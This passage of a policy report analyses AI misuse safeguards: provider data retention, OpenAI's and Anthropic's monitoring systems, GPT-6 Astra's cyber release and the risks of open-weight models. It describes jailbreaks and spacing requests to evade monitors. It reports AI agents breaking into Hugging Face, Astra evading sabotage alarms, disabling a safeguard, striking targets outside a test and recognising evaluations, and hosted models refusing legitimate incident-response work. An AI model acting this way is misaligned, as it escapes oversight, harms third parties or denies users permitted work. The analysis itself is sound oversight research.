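As a compromise between storing everything and storing nothing, the provider could keep only a list of the attack components each user has obtained, as Isak and Dressman's detector does. But such a list covers only attacks that experts already know about. A provider that has kept the conversations can search them again when someone discovers a new kind of attack.

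Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not shown that 30 days is the right period. The length matters because an attacker can spread requests over time. Suppose an attack takes 40 requests, and the monitor raises an alarm if it finds ten of them together. An attacker who knows this can send nine, wait until the provider has deleted them, and send nine more. The attack then needs four waits, which take about four months in total if the provider keeps data for 30 days, but only four weeks if it keeps data for seven. Storage therefore slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop the attack. It does much less against someone with several accounts, unless the provider can link them.

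### Objections from Microsoft and regulated firms

Microsoft objected almost immediately. It was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the new terms, according to a Reuters report of 10 June relayed by PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft worried that employees might inadvertently share customer data and corporate details, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Microsoft was still offering Fable 5 to customers through its Foundry cloud service, which is consistent with the internal limits because a company can sell a product on terms it has not yet accepted for its own confidential information.

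Banks, hospitals and law firms had more specific obligations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what they told the company:

- A firm that lets another company store its data has to notify all its own customers and update its contracts.
- It also has internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data.
- Many firms have rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. They wanted their own staff, who already have the training and clearance, to review any alarms.

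CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also describes storing proprietary data as a violation of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This overstates the problem, because the GDPR protects personal data and allows companies to store it under certain conditions. But a firm would have to make sure that Anthropic met those conditions.

Stored data can also end up with people neither company chose. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that during the *New York Times*’s copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. The article also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, declined to run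 its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing the questions.

Drug companies had similar fears for their trade secrets when governments proposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. A business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can avoid them more easily, by buying from a competitor. In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

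### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it announced in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible business customers would keep zero data retention, and that it was testing a new system called Private Safety Processing with some of them. It is meant to work like this:

1. A customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
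2. Automated software examines related conversations together. It looks for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
3. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only what type of activity it was and how severe.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the customer.
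5. The customer can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

The one exception is that OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, as well as a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The public beta opened on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. With all its privacy options turned on, the system works as follows:

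1. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies after the transfer, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological attacks, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
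3. If the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", which describes the problem without including any prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the case, reads the flagged conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic normally runs the detection itself. On Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google's own version of the Claude service, the cloud company runs it instead, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

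| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and answers from related conversations | Prompts and answers in a rolling window |
| Who receives the alert | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer |
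| What the AI company learns | Type and severity of the activity | What the customer reports back |
| Who can act on the alert | OpenAI and the customer | The customer first, then Anthropic if it learns enough |

The biggest difference is that OpenAI receives its own signal, which the customer cannot withhold. Before Anthropic announced its system, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the two companies' positions almost the other way round in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI was satisfied with holding the alert and leaving the case with the customer. Anthropic's new system leaves both the alert and the case largely with the customer.

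Customers with zero retention under the new system also cannot submit batches of requests for later processing or use Anthropic's hosted AI agents, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. *API and data retention* also states that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero retention. That seems to conflict with the promise to keep no copies, and a bank's lawyers would want Anthropic to explain it.

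### What outsiders can check

Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that their software still can. It has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Customers therefore have to trust that the software reports only what the company has promised.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two technical ways to reduce the need for trust. Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of a computer, where even the computer's operator should not be able to read the data. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. A customer could use both to ensure that it releases its key only to the agreed scanning program. New START inspectors dealt with a similar problem when they counted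 warheads under covers that hid the design. Checking software is harder because it keeps changing, and Tetali lists updates among the remaining challenges, along with appeals and incidents.

OpenAI promised to publish a technical paper on its system in September, but does not appear to have done so by early December. By early September, neither company had published an independent audit or the specific criteria its software uses to decide what is unsafe. Pogorelec, reporting on Anthropic's beta in late November, does not mention an audit either. Gogia considers such systems entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with indicators derived from data, but thinks the hard part is verifying them.

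Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret. If it published the length of its rolling window, attackers would know how long to wait between steps. An outside auditor could still test the system confidentially with staged attacks and publish only the share of attacks the system detected and the number of false alarms.

### Zero retention before the new system was ready

From September, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, became available to them. It later added Fable 5.2. The arrangement covers a company's own internal applications, though some products built on Claude may also offer it to their business customers. For customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it lasts until 31 December 2026.

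By Anthropic's own standard, it gave some customers more access than it could adequately monitor. In August the company called storing customer data essential, but it waived the requirement for some customers within about three weeks. The rule was made for these customers, since it had changed nothing for organisations without zero retention. The public beta of the replacement opened almost twelve weeks after the announcement, and in the meantime Anthropic released a newer model under the same exemption.

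Anthropic's usage rules, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still covered all traffic, and it could withdraw the exemption if it found misuse. Fable's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves some margin for error. But Anthropic no longer stored these customers' unflagged conversations, and it had introduced the 30-day rule largely to have those available.

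The best defence of the exemption is that eligible customers, such as a bank using Claude for its own work, are less likely to misuse a model than anonymous users with a payment card. The proportional rule allows for this, because a provider needs less monitoring where it expects less misuse. But Anthropic had also justified storage by saying that thieves using enterprise customers' credentials were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic, and a key stolen from a well-known bank is as useful to a thief as any other.

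Commercial pressure probably played a part. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plans the day after OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic must have started work earlier, because it designed the system with 100 customers. In August, Anthropic had warned that the rule would be costly if competitors did not follow it, and one competitor had publicly chosen not to. There are no public reports of harm from the exemption, but this is weak evidence that it caused none, because the exemption removed one of the ways to discover harm.

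A stricter version of the proportional rule would have kept these customers on older models until the new system was ready, so they would have gone without a better model for a few months. New START raised the same problem when inspections ended but the limits stayed in place. In both cases, following the rule would have meant giving up something valuable because the monitoring had fallen short.

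### Customers reviewing their own alerts

The main weakness of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is that Anthropic's software monitors the customer, but the customer decides whether an alert shows a violation. Western delegates rejected a similar arrangement in 1958, when they refused to rely on seismic stations run by the country under suspicion. An AI customer has less opportunity than such a country to tamper with the evidence, because every request passes through the provider's real-time checks. But the customer can dismiss an alert, explain it away or take weeks to answer, and a company that is misusing the model has a strong incentive to do so.

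Anthropic replies in effect that most customers want to catch the same people it does. Someone who has stolen a company's access key is attacking that company too. Businesses already monitor their employees for theft and sabotage, and they told Anthropic they wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents. The reply is good for stolen keys but weaker for an employee's crime or an AI agent that has broken into another company's system. The customer would want to stop either, but it might also want to avoid bad publicity and a lawsuit.

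Customers are also better placed to judge many alerts. If an alert shows someone probing a payment system for flaws, the bank's security team can check whether it ordered the test. Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess from the conversation. Since most alarms about rare misuse are false, having customers check them could save a lot of work and spare honest users from suspension. But the customer needs enough staff to do this. Gogia thinks zero retention only moves the work of investigating to the customer.

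No customer can see what is happening at the others. A group that had stolen access keys from ten companies could do a tenth of its work through each, and each company's security team would find only a small, puzzling incident. A provider that stored all the conversations could compare them. This is harder when each customer's records are stored separately under a different encryption key, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether its software can link alerts from different customers.

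A cloud provider can review conversations instead of the customer or the AI company. Under the standard terms for Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS stores the conversations for human review within its own environment and does not share them with Anthropic. Under Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, authorised Google employees can assess flagged prompts, ask the customer about them and suspend its access if the problem continues. Cloud providers are not neutral, because they also want to keep their customers, but they have less to hide than a customer whose own employee was flagged. Their review does not satisfy a firm whose rules let only its own staff see the material.

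For such firms, Anthropic could copy OpenAI by receiving the type and severity of every alert. It still could not read the conversations, but it would know when a customer had left a serious alert unanswered. It could then ask for an explanation and suspend access if none came. The IAEA treats governments similarly when it cannot account for their nuclear material, though unlike an AI company, it cannot cut off the supply.

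## GPT-6 Astra, a broad release at the highest cyber risk rating

Stored conversations mainly help a provider find misuse that has already begun. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it relied more on blocking dangerous requests. Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's highest risk rating for cybersecurity, but the company released it broadly instead of limiting it to vetted users.

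### What a Critical rating requires

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI first published them in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

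- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working exploits without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it first judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. They use a detailed report on the safeguards, and the public gets a summary of it. This is close to the proportional rule, except that the company selling the model also judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

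### How Astra got the rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*).

Some of the evidence came from standard tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but it may have relied partly on memory. In one task it failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first limited to government-approved customers. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. On ExploitGym, a harder set of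 869 challenges, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real, well-defended software. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took less than 12 hours to find flaws in an operating system and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control.

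Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's summary of the rating matches the first condition, which requires success against many well-defended systems, but the company has described only two such attacks from its own tests in any detail. Unless Astra also meets the second condition, the rating may be slightly too high. Overrating the risk would be safer than underrating it, especially since OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do with better tools or more time.

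### Why OpenAI delayed the release

OpenAI had reason for caution because its AI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym tasks. No malicious user was involved, so OpenAI had to guard against harmful actions by its own models as well as misuse by its customers.

Astra was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions until 28 August, and delayed the release to strengthen and test protections against misuse.

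### Who got which abilities

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its vetted access programme for security work. ChatGPT's paying users and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer these functions to more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer blocks. Individuals can also apply for Daybreak Blue if they verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

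OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with and without this setting:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Ordinary customers therefore use a model that can write exploits, and only the safeguards stop it from doing so for them. Anthropic had used the same kind of structured access for Claude Fable 5. But the 2.4% figure measures how often Astra completes such tasks by default, so it doesn't show how often a determined attacker could trick it into helping.

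Daybreak Blue also has limits. Under this setting, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which goes beyond what the setting is meant to allow.

OpenAI says it will expand access and safeguards together. This commitment matches the proportional rule, but the company has named only general goals, such as stronger verification and more precise safeguards. Without a target such as a minimum detection rate, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is widening access because monitoring has improved or because customers want it.

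### Blocking misuse

OpenAI has several layers of protection against malicious users:

1. It trains Astra to refuse forbidden requests. For accounts that look risky, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that also refuses most ambiguous security work.
2. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology. If it does, a second model judges how risky the answer is and can block it.
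3. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numbers inside Astra as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds the answer back until a separate check has cleared or blocked it.
4. OpenAI reviews accounts that raise enough alarms, for example through repeated attempts to combine exploits. It can restrict, suspend or ban them.

OpenAI tested the first layer alone with requests that other AI models had written to get around the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past this layer, and the other layers would have to stop it.

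The company also tested the layers together. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. An automated search, which used at least 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. These results are encouraging, but they do not rule out more jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks that some broadly reusable ones probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

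### Monitoring what the model does

A separate system monitors Astra for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked, such as deleting data or copying private files. The system reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the system finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the task.

In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review the suspicious action and decide whether to continue. Tasks that developers run through OpenAI's programming interface (API) stop instead. Asking the user makes sense if Astra has misunderstood its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the attack, so the blocks on misuse have to handle that case.

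This monitor runs alongside Astra and does not approve each action beforehand. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, and that it may miss some bad behaviour. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces lacks the monitor. For some requests through another, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot connect the steps of a task or pause the task.

The bigger worry is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. Astra writes less about what it is doing and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that Astra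 could solve maths problems this way that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering alarms that call in the security team. Monitors with access to the model's actions performed much better than those with access only to its reasoning.

This matters more for a repeat of the Hugging Face incident than for misuse by customers, because OpenAI can still read a malicious user's requests. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions, so it needs catching less often. That may be true, but the release then depends more on the model behaving well and less on OpenAI's ability to check that it does. The company says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well, but it has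 not said what the limit is.

### Interrupting legitimate work

OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. It expected more interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the warning two days before the release.

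In one test, OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. The company's monitor flagged 34 of them (0.06%) for serious overreach, a rate of about 630 per million tasks. Some flags were justified, including one raised when Astra changed a safeguard so that it could install unreviewed code. The rate is only a rough guide to customers' use, because their work differs from that of OpenAI's staff and the figure leaves out everything the misuse filters block.

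The interruptions are probably worst for developers. A person using ChatGPT can look at the problem and carry on, but a developer may not notice until morning that an automated job stopped overnight.

### The assumption behind the release

OpenAI's case for the release assumes that a company can safely offer a dangerous capability to everyone if it blocks the dangerous uses or catches them in time. Unlike arms control inspectors, who can only report what they find, OpenAI can prevent harm by blocking an exploit, even if it never learns who asked for it.

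But blocking and catching can fail together, because if the software wrongly classifies a harmful request as honest research, it neither blocks the answer nor raises an alarm. Reviewing accounts helps only if some of the attacker's other requests look suspicious. OpenAI recognises that a user can combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack. It has given its monitors a wider view of high-risk users' activity to catch this, but an attacker who has not yet raised suspicion may not be classed as high-risk.

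The meaning of "in time" depends on the harm. OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. Its worst cases are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. Any of these would probably take many steps and give the monitors many chances to catch it, unlike a single exploit for one hospital. The safeguards could therefore meet OpenAI's standard and still let through attacks that would be disastrous for the victim.

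### Since the release

OpenAI has updated Astra's system card several times, but none of the listed changes includes a figure for misuse by customers, so the published evidence still comes mainly from pre-release tests.

On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the GPT-6 family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. A week later it added Dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. People are less likely to be watching when an always-on agent does something wrong, so more depends on the automatic monitor.

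In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that researchers were using a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Good results for GPT-6 Astra may not hold for the newer version. For example, the classifiers that monitor a model's internal numbers need separate training for each model.

### Who can check the safeguards?

Astra's release shows why OpenAI has described outside testing as a protection against a company confirming its own beliefs. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked decoy systems placed near difficult hacking tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute ran a simulated hacking test in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra went after targets outside the test, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out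 internet use more clearly, it did so in only 2 of 500. The institute had found a weakness that OpenAI's decoy test missed, although Astra often identified the situation as possibly simulated and might behave differently in a real one.

Outside testers have had little time and limited independence. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had three days with Astra before release. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra often realised it was being tested. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. In October METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, on which the company had based Astra's external monitor; OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its products, but METR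 has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and neither project is about catching malicious customers.

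Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can also remove confidential information from the findings before publication. The company replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the work valuable but agrees the access is not what Altman promised.

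One useful concession lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether Apollo searched thoroughly and found no problem or was unable to look. IAEA inspectors make the same distinction when they report that they could not verify a country's uranium.

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what private access can add. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report was about models misbehaving on their own, not misuse by customers.

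OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are settled. To find out how much misuse a company misses, the auditors would need to stage attacks through ordinary accounts.

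Illinois law requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. The first of these audits will come at least 16 months after Astra's release.

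## Open-weight models, beyond the provider's monitoring

OpenAI can block a request to GPT-6 Astra or close an account because every user has to go through its service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own hardware. Once a developer publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it can no longer monitor users, suspend them or recall a copy, and other people can remove the model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as "persistent and irreversible".

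Open-weight models' safeguards can be weak even before anyone removes them. The safeguards on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, barely hindered AISI's hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still monitor them, much as OpenAI monitors its own customers. But a customer who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model on a private machine, so this monitoring works mainly on people who are careless or lack the hardware.

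### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a capability works only until somebody publishes another model that has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

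Part of the difference is real, because open-weight models seem weaker at hacking than at other work. Epoch AI's own index of general ability showed an average gap of only four months in the first part of 2026. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general measure. But it scored 32.2% on a British and American government test of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Some of this weakness may be deliberate. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

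The dates and tests also differ. Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It had reached 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Lee and Barry had finished their comparison. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up.

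The most useful comparison for decisions about access is with a model that a developer restricted, such as Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights just under five months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 in June. That fits AISI's July estimate of a four to seven month gap in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

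### What a six-month head start is worth

Giving defenders early access to a restricted model protects them fully only if they can fix the flaws it exposes by the time an open-weight model that can expose the same flaws is released.

If attackers can download the capability after six months (L = 6) and defenders need three months to finish their fixes (M = 3), defenders finish three months before attackers can download it. If defenders need twelve months (M = 12), attackers have six months to exploit whatever is not yet fixed.

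Restriction still helps in the second case. If defenders fix flaws at a steady rate, they will have dealt with half of them by month six:

| With L = 6 | M = 3 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws still open when the open-weight model arrives | 0% | 50% |
| Average time a flaw is open to these attackers | 0 months | 1.5 months |
| The same average without any restriction | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Even when M is twice L, the head start removes three quarters of the exposure. But the remaining flaws are probably in the most neglected software and the organisations with the fewest staff, and an attacker needs only one flaw.

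Evidence from 2026 suggests that M varies greatly. During Project Glasswing, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in one version of Firefox, while several maintainers of other open-source projects struggled to keep up.

Before users install a fix, it can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The dangerous period for such flaws starts when developers publish the fix, so developers can shorten it by shipping the fix sooner.

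At the other extreme, some organisations leave flaws unpatched for years. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) argued in September that most criminals do not need AI to find new flaws because the old ones still work so well.

M = 3 therefore seems plausible for well-staffed projects whose users update automatically, and M = 12 or more for much of the rest. Nobody has good figures for the whole process from getting a model to having working protection.

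### When withholding hurts defenders more than attackers

The comparison of L and M assumes that all attackers have to wait for the open-weight model and that defenders already have the restricted one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops both assumptions. It models how fast different groups can get a substitute for a withheld model, for example by stealing it, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign equivalent.

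In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a rate of λS per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of λD. These rates are constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative values of 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A third group, opportunistic attackers, has few alternatives to easy public access.

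The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then adds more to the defenders' capability than to the adversaries'. The chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and release raises that chance to 100%. After one year, Commey's values give:

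| Group | Chance of having a substitute | What release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | 0% | 100 points |

Publishing the model would help defenders more than it would help foreign spies, but the last row shows that it would help small-time criminals most of all. The result therefore doesn't justify release by itself. Whether the benefits would outweigh the harm depends on how much harm each group would do and how much protection defenders would produce.

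The result also reverses if defenders are better at finding substitutes. With λS = 0.2 and λD = 1.5, release would add 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders.

Withholding a model's weights looks worst when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because it denies defenders a tool without reducing that state's capability. The only remaining reasons to withhold them are to keep the model from less capable attackers and to avoid a release that nobody can undo.

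Hosted models can refuse to help defenders even when the defenders have access to them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff urgently needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. This is only one incident, and Commey suggests that providers could solve the problem by approving emergency responders in advance.

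Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and τ is the length of the head start, both measured in years. A six-month head start means τ = 0.5. With λS = 0.95, a defender who needs three months on average (μ = 4) has a 74% chance of being in time. One who needs twelve months on average (μ = 1) has a 32% chance. The simpler comparison of L and M promised full protection in the first case. The formula gives less because some defenders take longer than the average, and some adversaries find a quicker route.

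The paper then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders access first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Default safeguards do well because they deter casual users, even though experts can remove them. But Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Narrower ranges reduced the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%. The model is therefore more useful to a developer for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy. The results depend heavily on the level of opportunistic misuse, with controlled access doing best in 38.2% of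 the combinations in the highest quarter of the misuse range and only 2.5% of those in the lowest.

### A proposal to keep the most capable weights private

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators decide which models developers may publish. Their scheme has three tiers:

- **AI for Learning:** models with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone can download and use anonymously.
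- **AI for Exploration:** more capable models for research and business. Weaker ones might have open weights, while stronger ones might require registration, identity checks and monitoring.
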